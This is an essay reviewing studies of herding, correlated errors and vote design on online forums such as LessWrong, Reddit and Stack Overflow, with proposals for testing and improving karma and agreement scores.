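| Voters | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
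| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

When r is above zero, the effective number of voters cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2, having ten times as many voters adds almost nothing. Two groups of 50 that use different sources, with r = 0.2 inside each group and no correlation between the groups, are worth about 9 independent voters, nearly twice as many as 100 people from one group.

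Here, r is the correlation between voters' errors. When readers agree that a proof works because each of them checked it, they aren't making a shared mistake, and their agreement is good evidence. Nobody knows the truth about AI risk, so we can't measure voters' errors directly, and 0.2 is only an illustration. LessWrong could estimate r for its voters from old comments whose predictions people can now check, though voters may share more mistakes about distant events than about near ones.

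Kauk's study, an extreme example of shared sources, put the researchers' question about extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers. Because developers train their models on much of the same text, 241 answers of around 10 per cent provide far fewer than 241 independent reasons to believe the figure. The formula applies to specialists too. The summit's 59 attendees probably read one another's work, and the Alignment Forum's members chose one another partly for work they admired.

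### How dissenting posts fare

Complaints of groupthink are common on both forums. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that concentrated voting power makes it worse. A LessWrong user who came mainly for AI safety disliked the groupthink there and valued the people who argued against it. This user loved the separate agreement vote and was pleased that it worked as well as it did, but wished people respected the distinction more. One EA Forum reader often expected a well-known figure or "a variation of a favorite EA tune" when they saw a post with hundreds of karma.

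Some results fit the complaint. Of the 115 posts in the 2019 results, "The AI Timelines Scam", which argued that people had self-interested reasons to predict advanced AI soon, came second from last. Last place went to the transcript of a debate in which LeCun and others disputed whether AI systems would seek power. In the 2023 results, an essay urging governments to shut down advanced AI development came 6th. "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" came 87th, and "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn", which attacks a common argument for sudden danger, came 127th. Only the top 50 appear on the site's page of best posts.

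Other results don't fit this pattern. In the early votes on 2022 posts, reported in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe ranked first, but "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" ranked 4th and "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" ranked 12th. "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", an attack on a popular area of safety research, came 26th in the 2023 results. When someone complained that AI risk dominated LessWrong, another user pointed to a post that offered to bet against people who expected advanced AI soon and had more than three times the karma of any other recent post.

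Organisers also sometimes reward unpopular reviewers. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* singles out Zack Davis as the reviewer voters disagreed with most. Its author says that few reviews influenced his own vote, but at least one of Davis's did.

The most successful dissenters tend to share many of their readers' views. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an estimate of 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, who wrote "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". That is far below Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95, but far above the researchers' median of 5. The success of Christiano's post shows that LessWrong's users welcome a serious challenge to their most famous writer. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat an equally good post by someone who thinks the whole concern is misguided.

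A handful of titles can't show whether LessWrong's voting reflects groupthink, because posts that rank low may simply be worse. LessWrong could ask specialists from outside the community to rate a sample of posts for and against its common views, without showing them the authors or the karma. If the specialists consistently rated the dissenting posts more favorably than LessWrong's voters did, the case for groupthink would be much stronger. The specialists would need to hold varied views, or the test would only replace one group's bias with another's.

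"Thoughts on Human Models" shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. It warned against relying on AI systems with detailed models of people, as nearly all the concrete plans for safe AI did. It tied for 76th place in the 2019 results, although a colleague of one of its authors considered it one of the five or so most important safety posts of the previous five years. When the colleague said so in a comment on the results, another researcher replied with answers to most of the post's arguments. That author then reread the post and decided that it had probably failed to convey his real reason, which was that people can't easily separate safe reasoning about humans from dangerous reasoning about them. The colleague regretted not writing a review before the vote, because it might have started the same discussion then.

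## Social news sites: experiments on how early votes steer later ones

A post that does well in its first hour usually finishes with a high score. Its first readers may have recognised a good post, and later readers may have reached the same opinion on their own. But the early votes may have swayed later voters, or moved the post up the page so that more people voted on it. Nobody can work out which of these happened from the post's final karma, or even from a full record of when each vote arrived.

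One way around the problem is to compare ratings of the same item on two sites. Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, matched beers across two beer-rating sites and selected those whose first rating was in the top 15 per cent on one site and the bottom 15 per cent on the other. If first ratings had no influence, later ratings should have been about the same on both sites. Instead, the second rating was on average half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first had been high, and some difference remained after 20 or more ratings. However, a beer might really suit one site's users better, since about three-quarters of one site's users are American and fewer than half of the other's are. Experiments that assign the first vote at random avoid confusing such differences in taste with the effect of the first vote.

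### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site much like Reddit, which they agreed not to name. For five months they gave some new comments an immediate upvote, gave others an immediate downvote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 got the upvote, 1,942 got the downvote and 95,290 got neither.

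A planted upvote made the next person to see a comment 32 per cent more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 people would normally upvote a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after a planted upvote. The effect built up as more people voted, and the final ratings of these comments were on average 25 per cent higher than those of untouched comments.

An increase of a quarter was less than a point for the average comment. The comments received only 308,515 later ratings between them, or about three each, so the average score can't have been much above 3. For a typical comment, the planted vote changed very little. The risk is greater for the few comments that become very popular, and MIT News reports that an upvoted comment was 30 per cent more likely to end with a very high rating.

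The site listed comments by age, so a planted vote didn't move a comment up or down the page. Readers were reacting to the score itself, which makes the result good evidence of herding in the strict sense.

### Changed opinions or more voters

A planted upvote could raise a comment's final score by making readers think better of the comment, or by drawing in more voters without changing what anybody thinks. Suppose ten people would normally vote on a comment, eight of them up and two down, for a score of +6. The score would rise by a quarter, to +7.5, if the share of upvotes went from 80 to 87.5 per cent, or if the share stayed at 80 per cent but the average number of voters went from 10 to 12.5.

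Muchnik and colleagues concluded that planted votes changed both how many people voted and how some of them judged the comments. Taylor's blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* explains how they separated the two effects. They followed the same users over many comments, including those on which a user didn't vote. Planted upvotes and downvotes both brought out more voters, but there was little sign that they brought out a different sort of voter, such as people who upvote nearly everything. The proportion of upvotes did change within groups of users, so some people must have judged the comments differently.

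The distinction matters for how a site displays its votes. Showing votes as a percentage, as some EA Forum users wanted for agreement, removes the effect of extra turnout but not the effect of readers changing their opinions.

A planted downvote, by contrast, had little effect on final scores. Some readers followed it with downvotes, but more responded with upvotes. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence and tend to "correct" it. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, wondered whether the asymmetry came from a generally positive mood on this site.

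Herding also varied by topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". I wouldn't conclude from this that technical subjects, and so a forum about AI research, are immune. The 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over seven topics, an average of fewer than 600 each, and an effect of less than a point is easy to miss in a group that small.

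### The same idea on Reddit

Reddit sorts by votes, which makes it more like LessWrong than the unnamed site was. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program between September 2013 and January 2014 that picked Reddit's newest post every two minutes. After a random delay of up to an hour, the program gave the post an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same with new comments on a post that was rising quickly. Four days later the researchers recorded each score and subtracted their own vote. They ended up with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

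| Change in average final score | After a planted upvote | After a planted downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed site, comments | +25% | No lasting change |
| Reddit, posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit, comments | No significant change | −37.4% |

A few Reddit posts with scores in the thousands pulled these averages up, while at least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the posts alone, found that a planted upvote left the median score at 2 and a planted downvote lowered it to 1. The upvote made more difference among the highest-scoring posts, raising a post's chance of reaching 2,000 by 24.6 per cent.

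The table's "no significant change" for upvoted comments is also less firm than it looks, because it refers only to average scores. Tests that compared the full range of scores found a difference between upvoted and untouched comments, and they are probably the better guide with data this skewed.

### Why the false downvotes lasted on Reddit

The 2015 report called the disagreement with Muchnik's result "unclear and worthy of further investigation". By 2016, Glenski and Weninger had a fairly convincing explanation for most of it. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment. Downvoted comments kept their position on the unnamed site, so sympathetic readers kept coming across them, but on Reddit they dropped below their neighbours. Reddit also shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one early downvote could hide a comment in a long thread. That would explain why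 downvotes hurt comments so much more than posts.

Friendship may have played a part too. The unnamed site let users mark one another as friends, and Watts thought friends had undone the downvotes. Reddit users, by contrast, mostly deal with strangers. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9 per cent of comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

If visibility explains the results, the Reddit figures don't really measure herding, because they combine readers who were swayed by a score with readers who never saw the comment. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gains of upvoted posts largely to visibility. However, they didn't record each comment's position on the page, so they couldn't check how much of the 37.4 per cent came from position.

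The Reddit result is the more worrying one for LessWrong and the EA Forum, since both sites sort comments by karma. They are also small enough for regulars to know one another, so more people may upvote a comment to counter an early downvote, but they need to see it first. One participant in the discussion of *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* suggested collapsing a comment only after at least two people had downvoted it, however strong their votes. This looks like an easy fix, because it stops any one person from hiding a comment before others have had a chance to disagree.

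### A small test on LessWrong

The only experiment of this sort on LessWrong seems to be an informal one from 2012, when the site had a single karma score. A user had noticed that the first comment under many top posts began with "upvoted", and Gwern tested whether such comments helped in *LW anchoring experiment*. After a new post went up, he or another participating author flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, with a stock reason such as "not enough math". They cast no actual vote, and Gwern noted the post's karma a month later.

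The eight posts with a positive first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. One very popular post accounts for much of the gap, and without it the positive group averages 33. The p-value was 0.11 with that post and 0.20 without it, so chance could easily have produced a difference this large. Gwern also tried a model that gave a far smaller p-value, but it assumes that karma varies much less from post to post than it did here.

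Gwern still took the results as some evidence of an effect, arguing that 17 posts could only have given a significant result if the effect were enormous. He was right that the sample was too small, since he would have needed more than 50 posts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 12 points. But the results are compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

It also tested the effect of comments such as "Downvoted, not very interesting" rather than of a visible score. Readers can reject such a comment as one person's opinion. LessWrong's readers voted the negative comments down to about −6 on average and left the positive ones near zero.

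### Whether a crowd corrects itself

A bad start would matter less if later ratings eventually washed it out. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, worked out when this should happen. Theirs is a mathematical model, not an experiment. Each person has a private opinion r of an item and sees the average x of all earlier ratings. The rating she gives is

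λx + (1 − λ)r,

where λ is how far she lets the average pull her, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

If λ has nothing to do with people's opinions, the average ends up at the true mean of those opinions, whatever the first few raters did. The trouble starts when people with one opinion are easier to sway than people with another. The average then settles at

true mean − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − mean of λ),

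where Cov(λ, r) is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher opinions are more easily swayed.

Suppose half of an essay's readers would privately give it 9 out of 10 and the other half 5, so the true mean is 7. If everyone has λ = 0.5, the average approaches 7. If the admirers are easily swayed (λ = 0.8) and the critics are stubborn (λ = 0.2), the average settles at 5.8 because the critics' private ratings carry more weight, and adding more readers doesn't correct this. On a forum, this would favour whichever side is more sure of itself, which may not be the side with better reasons.

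Early ratings can also have a permanent effect in the model. In simulations with 10,000 raters whose opinions were polarised, the average could settle at either of two widely separated values, depending on the order in which the same people arrived. Kontalexi and colleagues prove that this can't happen if people pay less attention to an average the further it lies from their own view. It happens only if people defer more when the crowd disagrees with them more, perhaps because they suspect that they have missed something, as many readers of a technical argument do.

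Unlike the ratings in the model, karma is a sum. An average can drift back after a lucky start, but on a site that ranks by totals, a comment that gains twenty extra early votes keeps them.

### Hiding the score

The obvious remedy is to hide the vote counts. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tested how seeing counts affects people by paying participants 12 cents each to recommend science stories from a list of 100. Some participants saw how many earlier participants had recommended each story. Others saw no counts, including a control group that saw the stories in random order. The researchers used the control group to estimate how appealing each story was and how much attention each position on the list received.

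A story near the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. The counts mattered roughly half as much as either position or the story itself. People who clicked through to a story recommended it 50 per cent of the time without counts and 66 per cent with them. The increase held when the researchers compared the same stories with and without counts, so it wasn't just that people clicked on better stories when they could see the counts.

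So herding made the popular stories even more popular. But the final totals matched the stories' underlying appeal about as well with counts as without. When everyone saw the stories in the same fixed order, the match was weaker with counts, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw the counts also finished about 20 per cent sooner. Among people who opened any stories, those who saw the counts opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who didn't. This supports Habryka's objection that readers need karma to decide what to read. But "appeal" here means what other people chose from a title and summary, so the experiment can't show whether counts help readers find sound arguments.

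Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. This is only a partial remedy, because votes still determine the order of the comments. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 68 matched communities about programming and data science, some of which hid scores. Communities that hid scores had more comments, both good and bad, but fewer that contained code, perhaps because a public score is part of the reward for the extra work of writing them.

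Tausczik and Cupani also predicted that hiding scores would draw attention away from the earliest comments and lead to longer discussions, but they found little or no evidence of either effect. One likely reason is that early comments stay at the top even when their scores are hidden. The study is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial because moderators chose whether to hide scores, and the communities of moderators who worry about bandwagons may differ in other ways.

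Users may also miss vote counts when they are hidden. Tildes, a small discussion site, hid comment vote counts for just over a week in a trial, then asked for feedback in *Comment vote counts are now visible again*. One user said the site had felt smaller and lonelier.

### Delays, random order and blind votes

Turner's proposal to hide scores for an hour keeps most of what readers use karma for. The Reddit experiment offers it some indirect support, because a planted upvote on a comment had less effect the later it came, and after an hour the tests couldn't reliably detect any effect. But a planted upvote on a post had nearly as much effect after an hour as it did immediately. LessWrong's threads also move more slowly than Reddit's, so a delay there might have to last a day to cover the same number of votes.

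Votes can still affect the order of the page when a site hides or delays the scores. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave random upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Among unanswered questions, an upvote raised the chance of getting an answer within four weeks by 7.9 percentage points. People whose questions were upvoted also became more likely to answer someone else's. A second upvote had no detectable further effect. An early vote can therefore determine whether a discussion happens, and a site that hides scores from readers should probably still show them to the author.

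Sites can counter the effect of position directly by showing items in random order. Glenski and Weninger summarise earlier work by Lerman and Hogg, in which random order gave the least biased ratings but made people look through a lot of dull material. A LessWrong user suggested a milder form, with three random comments at the top of each thread and their scores hidden. Someone replied that even popular posts have only five to ten top-level comments, so this would more or less abolish sorting.

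Another suggestion was to keep scores visible but let only readers who hadn't seen a comment's karma vote on it, or give their votes more weight. This has some appeal, since a blind vote adds information that the total doesn't already contain. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) found no evidence of herding among conference reviewers, who record their own scores before they discuss a paper. But allowing only blind votes would exclude most people, because they use karma to choose what to read.

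Another user proposed adding a little random noise to the displayed scores and checking whose votes followed it, to shame people out of following the crowd. The method would be more useful as a measurement, because any link between the noise and later votes must come from herding.

A site could also leave the page unchanged and correct the totals afterwards. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) describes a statistical method that tries to remove the effects of both position and herding. The method might produce a better ranking, but readers would have to trust a score that no longer matched the votes.

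### When readers see two scores

Nobody appears to have tested herding on a site that shows both karma and agreement, so its effects there can only be inferred from the experiments above.

The pessimistic guess is that a second score gives people a second number to follow. A reader who sees +25 agreement, as in Turner's example, is probably influenced more than one who sees the single vote in Muchnik's experiment. The agreement score could also influence karma votes. Suppose three regulars with 10,000 karma each cast strong disagreement votes on a new comment, bringing its agreement score to −27. The next reader starts out suspicious, finds a flaw she would otherwise have forgiven, and downvotes the comment's karma, which moves it down the page.

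False disagreement votes might also go uncorrected for longer than false downvotes. People seem to correct downvotes because those votes look unfair to the author. A disagreement vote doesn't lower the author's karma, so a reader who finds a good comment at −5 agreement has less reason to correct the score.

The hopeful guess is that people learn to vote on quality and agreement separately by seeing both scores. Someone who sees +30 karma beside −12 agreement learns that earlier readers valued a comment they didn't believe, and may feel free to do the same. Turner came round to a similar view in the discussion, hoping that LessWrong's readers could know a comment had high karma without being drawn into agreeing with it.

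Both guesses could be right, depending on who votes first. If people follow each score separately, herding will preserve whatever pattern the early voters set. For example, if the first few readers upvote a dissenting comment but mark that they disagree with it, later voters will tend to keep it visible and disputed. Later voters will also copy early voters who give a comment the same vote on both scores, which would be another reason the two scores are closely related on the EA Forum.

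Agreement scores are unusually well suited to testing whether early votes steer later ones, because hiding the scores doesn't change the order of comments on the page. LessWrong could hide a comment's agreement score from a random half of its readers until they had voted, then compare how the two halves voted on the same comments, without planting any false votes. If 70 per cent of agreement votes are normally positive, about 2,500 votes would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 75 per cent. More votes would be needed if a few prolific users cast many of them. Comparing the two groups' karma votes would show whether seeing the agreement score also affects karma, though that effect is probably smaller and would need more data to detect.

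When one participant suggested an experiment on Turner's proposals, another replied that they had spent hundreds of hours on such tests on social platforms and had "basically never learned anything useful from them". That is a good reason to keep the test simple, and hiding one number from half the readers is about as simple as it can be.

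## Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News: telling people what a vote means

A site can try to make votes measure quality by telling people how to use its existing buttons. This takes almost no work to set up, and readers still vote with one click. But votes on most sites are anonymous, so nobody can tell whether a particular downvote followed the instructions.

### Four instructions for the same two arrows

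Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the oldest and largest of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. When a reader hovers over the voting arrows beside an answer, the up arrow shows "This answer is useful" and the down arrow shows "This answer is not useful". Neither label mentions agreement, but a reader who thinks an answer is wrong could reasonably call it not useful.

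Each Stack Exchange site has a companion site, called Meta, where users discuss how to run it. For most Meta posts, "votes reflect the perceived usefulness", according to the Stack Overflow help text quoted in *Is "voting different on Meta" for Codidact?*. But on posts tagged as feature requests, a vote "indicates agreement or disagreement with the proposed change", according to another passage of help text quoted in *Does voting on Japanese Language Meta mean agreement disagreement*.

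Reddit's etiquette guide discourages downvoting "an otherwise acceptable post because you don't personally like it". By contrast, Hacker News founder Paul Graham wrote in 2008 that on his site it was "ok to use the up and down arrows to express agreement". He reasoned that since people upvote for reasons other than politeness, they can also downvote for reasons other than rudeness.

Graham's rule is at least easy to follow. But Hacker News fades the text of comments with negative scores, so people who merely disagree with a comment can make it harder for everyone else to read. The site limits this a little by allowing only users with enough karma to downvote.

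Codidact, another network of question-and-answer sites, is more concrete than any of these, telling members of a religion community not to upvote a post just because it comes from the "right" denomination. Naming the exact temptation probably works better than asking people to vote on quality in general, since hardly anyone thinks their own vote is biased.

On Stack Exchange's Meta sites, users seem to vote by habit rather than by the written rule. An answer from around 2014 in *Should we downvote to disagree with a question* describes voting to show agreement or disagreement as nearly universal on these sites, even on the one where votes changed people's reputation scores. The user who wrote it thought it was too late to change the culture.

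As a workaround, the same answer suggests that a user who wants to propose X ask what to do about the situation and post X as an answer, rather than asking "Should we do X?" Votes on the question can then show whether the problem deserves discussion, while votes on the answer show support for the proposal. This allows two-axis voting with ordinary up and down arrows. It suits proposals well, but someone making an argument would have to split it into a topic and a claim.

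Voters sometimes have to explain in words what their votes mean. When Stack Overflow's staff announced a change in how the site sorted answers and asked the other Stack Exchange sites for their views, one user wrote, in a comment that got 48 upvotes, that their upvote was for asking each community, not necessarily for the change.

### What votes reward in practice

Even people who know a rule can apply it differently. When Stack Overflow was less than a year old, Skeet (2009) wrote in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* that his voting policy might not match other people's. On Reddit, the same etiquette guide covers thousands of communities, but users don't seem to vote for the same things in all of them.

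Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015), in *Talking to the crowd*, trained a program to distinguish comments with positive karma from those with negative karma, mainly by their wording. Guessing would have been right half the time. The program was right for 95.5 per cent of comments in Reddit's politics community and 93.3 per cent in world news, but only 44.5 per cent in AskScience, where people ask scientists questions.

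The result shows only that surface features of a political comment, such as its wording, predict its votes, while votes in AskScience depend on something the program couldn't detect, perhaps whether the answer was right. People voting on political comments may be reacting to which side a comment is on, which its vocabulary often reveals. But they may also be downvoting rude comments, which have a recognisable vocabulary too and which Reddit asks users to downvote.

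Downvotes were also rarer than one might expect from the complaints about them. Comments started with one point. Only 5 per cent of them had a lower score, and slightly more than half had exactly one point.

Telling people what a vote means doesn't help if they vote without reading. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) cites a finding that most Reddit users don't read the article they vote on. They can judge the headline and perhaps agree with it, but they can't know whether the reporting is good.

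Photographs make a useful comparison because they seldom contain a claim to agree with. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to collect 20,674 judgements of which image people preferred in 400 pairs from Reddit. Players saw the scores only after choosing. A majority of players preferred the image with more karma in only 68 per cent of pairs, but in nearly 90 per cent when one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its community. So a score can be a poor guide to what people like even when there is little to disagree with, and a rule against voting on agreement wouldn't fix that.

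Dev and colleagues tested whether an author's status also affects votes, using three Stack Exchange sites covering English, mathematics and computer use. Stack Exchange shows each author's reputation score and badges beside their answers. Authors with gold badges get more votes, but they may also write better answers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the popularity of the questions each author had previously answered. Someone who happened to answer a question that thousands of people later looked up would collect badges faster without being more able. If authors who had been lucky in this way also got more votes on new answers, the badges were probably the reason.

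Gold badges had a large effect on votes, 1.6 to 2.2 times what a simple comparison suggested. Bronze badges and the reputation score had small effects. Early votes mattered less than they had seemed to, because good answers attract votes both early and late. The method assumes that past luck has no other link to the quality of the new answer, which may not be quite true if popular questions attract better writers. Still, readers who vote for an answer because its writer has a gold badge are judging neither its quality nor whether they agree with it, however the vote is labelled.

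### The asker's choice and the crowd's score

On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can accept one answer, which gets a green tick separate from its vote score. Until September 2021, the accepted answer also stayed at the top of the page, even above answers with far more votes. One user complained that this made the tick count as an infinite number of votes.

Acceptance and upvotes come from people in different positions. The asker has the problem and can try the solution, so acceptance usually means that the answer worked at least once. But askers are often beginners, and some accept the first thing that works. In *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers*, a discussion on the site for the typesetting system TeX, one participant wrote that a quickly accepted answer may not apply to other cases or may work only by chance. Other voters may know much more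 about the subject, but many upvote an answer that merely looks convincing.

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it. This is weak evidence that the two signals are unrelated, because scores also depend on how many people see a question. A rejected answer to a famous question may have hundreds more votes than an accepted answer to an obscure one.

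A count from the TeX site is easier to interpret. The accepted answer didn't have the highest score on 8,958 questions, 4 per cent of the total. But acceptance and score can't conflict on most questions, because no answer has been accepted or there is only one answer. Across the network, about 48 per cent of questions had at least two answers, and askers had accepted one on about 59 per cent of those. If TeX is typical, acceptance and score could conflict on about 28 per cent of its questions and did on roughly one in seven of those.

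Votes and acceptance aren't independent either. Burghardt and colleagues found that people were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker accepted it than before, though its text may not have changed. A study summarised in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (2025) found that acceptance drew votes away from rival answers whose scores had been as high or higher.

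### Taking the tick off the top

Users had been asking Stack Overflow to stop pinning accepted answers since 2013, and the company finally did so as part of a project on outdated answers. Programming languages change, and an asker who accepted an answer in 2012 may never return to accept a newer one. It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2022) reviews research in which only about a fifth of obsolete answers were ever updated. Age is only part of the problem, because more than half of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when posted.

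Stack Overflow's staff announced that the project's research had shown they were "good to proceed", but gave no figures. Users argued over how much the experiment could prove. Some thought it showed that voters picked better answers than askers did, while another pointed out that it hadn't tested what to do when scores were tied.

Stack Overflow (2021) reported that December that about 17.0 million copies came from accepted answers and 18.8 million from others, so readers who looked only at accepted answers would miss a lot. One answer with nearly 5,000 upvotes had been copied 7,943 times but never accepted, perhaps because the asker hadn't visited the site since 2010. On average, accepted answers were copied more often, about seven times each compared with five for others, but they were still pinned at the top when the company collected the data, which must explain some of the difference.

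The staff first planned a single default for the whole network, but then let each site choose. The choices suggest that communities considered who could best judge an answer. Puzzling kept accepted answers pinned, probably because the person who sets a puzzle usually knows the solution. Parenting and Interpersonal Skills, where askers know their own circumstances best, also voted to keep the pin. Mathematics, Physics, Politics, Christianity and Judaism all removed it. On the last three, an asker can easily accept whichever answer suits their own convictions. A user who helped run Skeptics, a site for checking doubtful claims, said that acceptance didn't really make sense there and that pinning did harm. However, perhaps 30 people voted on behalf of sites with tens of thousands of users.

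Removing the pin can make a newer accepted answer hard to find. On the TeX site, a user who had asked how to give an editing program a dark theme later moved the tick to a newer answer. Six months later, that answer was still tied for eighth place in votes, so few readers would have found it without the pin. It is hard for a new answer to overtake one that has collected votes for years, so sorting by votes, like pinning, can keep outdated answers at the top.

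The most popular suggestion under the announcement was to put the accepted answer first when scores are tied. This seems right, because when two answers have one vote each, the asker's report that one of them worked is most of the information available. A TeX user proposed a more general version, in which acceptance would count as ten extra votes for sorting. That would raise the accepted answer on questions with few votes without placing it above an answer that hundreds of people prefer.

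### Order and length

Whichever signal controls the order of answers, the order then affects the votes. Of the answer features Burghardt and colleagues compared across 250 Stack Exchange communities, the best predictors of people's choices were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question. Both mattered more as the number of answers grew, and more to askers than to voters.

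Once the researchers accounted for an answer's share of the words on the page, its actual length had a slightly negative effect. People seemed to favour the answer that took up most of the page, rather than favouring long answers because they were better. A careful short answer to a popular question can therefore lose to a padded one, regardless of what the site says a vote means.

A software change gives better evidence of how an answer's position affects its votes. Before August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and afterwards it listed them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it. With 15 answers on the page, the older of two tied answers received about 45 per cent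 of the pair's votes when it always came first and about 35 per cent when the order was random. Since the random order put it first half the time, it must have received about 25 per cent when it came second.

The same researchers paid people to pick the best answer to each of ten questions about English, with the answers shown in random order. Some participants also saw invented scores that matched this order. When these participants chose among eight answers, 68 per cent of their choices came from the top four. When there were two answers, votes on real Stack Exchange sites split between first and second place in almost the same proportions as in the experiment. The researchers concluded that position usually matters more than quality. The match doesn't prove this, since real voters might choose the top answer slightly more often because it is slightly more often the better one.

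More encouragingly, when they averaged over all the positions an answer had appeared in, mostly the same answers ranked highest whether people saw two answers or eight. Readers seem to respond to something in the text itself, and a site could measure that response by showing new answers in random order for the first few dozen votes.

### When more criteria made feedback less welcome

If one score mixes several judgements, a site could give authors a separate score for each. Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018), in *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*, tested this on Brainly, a site where students help one another with homework. They hired people to rate recent answers by 55 Brainly users and randomly gave each user one of three kinds of feedback. The first was a single rating out of five stars. The second was also a single rating, but the raters had to consider whether the answer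 was appropriate, understandable and generalisable, meaning that the asker could use it to solve similar problems. The third gave a separate rating for each criterion.

The users then said how far they agreed with four statements about the feedback, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Feedback | "I agree with it" | "It was helpful" | "I will change my answers" | "It will be easy to use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
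| One rating, no criteria | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.67 | 4.41 |
| One rating, three criteria | 3.91 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.79 |
| Three ratings | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.38 | 3.78 |

The researchers had expected the opposite order. People like flattering feedback more, and raters were a little harsher when they had criteria, but the difference in helpfulness remained after the researchers controlled for the number of stars. Three ratings with criteria did not differ significantly from one, but 55 people may be too few to detect a modest benefit from the extra ratings.

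The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the researchers' own, so they weren't obviously wrong. In interviews, users liked the criteria in principle, but their concern was whether they had helped the person who asked, and some askers only wanted the answer. One user complained that raters expected more than the question required, which led to low marks for generalisability. The same user said authors can't tell from stars what the rater was thinking, and suggested a text box under each criterion.

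This counts against the assumption that authors will welcome more dimensions because they contain more information. A low mark for something the author wasn't attempting feels like the rater's mistake, and a number rarely shows how to improve. The four extra scales that LessWrong tried in January 2022 had the second problem, and possibly the first. The experiment is weaker evidence against an agreement score, which isn't meant as advice. Authors can find it informative to learn what readers believe, even if they don't want to change what they wrote.

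Feedback can work even when people dislike it, and students may learn most from criticism they resent. Frens and colleagues looked for later improvement and found no significant difference between the groups, but only 22 of the users wrote at least five more answers, too few to settle the question.

### Answers that readers can test

Telling voters to upvote useful answers works well for programming, partly because a useful answer usually has to be correct. If someone asks how to remove duplicates from a list, readers can run the suggested code in a minute, and they have little reason to upvote code that fails, however clearly its author explains it. Voters who confuse "this is right" with "this is good" do little damage, because the two judgements nearly always match.

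Stack Overflow also made the rule easier to follow by traditionally removing questions that were too subjective or likely to start an argument. This has begun to change. In February 2026, Stack Overflow opened its experiment with open-ended questions to all users, describing the site as having long been the place for a "single right answer" (Stack Overflow, 2026).

Even code can be useful and wrong, because a program that does what the asker wanted may still let an attacker in. Jallow (2025) repeated an earlier study and found insecure code in 7.72 per cent of accepted answers and 6.61 per cent of others. The gap is small, and only 11 per cent of the detection method's warnings were correct when Jallow checked it, so accepted answers may be no worse than others. But there is no sign that acceptance protects readers from faults the asker didn't test for.

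If people vote more on quality when answers can be checked for correctness, scores should match quality better on technical sites than on political ones. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* allows a rough check, because it compares the ranking of answers by votes with a ranking by helpfulness, as rated by the language model GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, the match was 0.08 for a programming topic, 0.11 for research mathematics, 0.08 for politics and 0.15 for philosophy.

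Votes therefore did no better on the technical sites, but this is weak evidence against the idea. GPT-4o may be a poor judge of research mathematics, and the mathematical questions in the sample had nearly nine answers each. Questions with that many answers are often requests for examples or opinions, not for a single proof.

The study also found that mathematicians' votes tended to follow the majority. It described this as herding, but voters who each checked the same proof independently would also agree.

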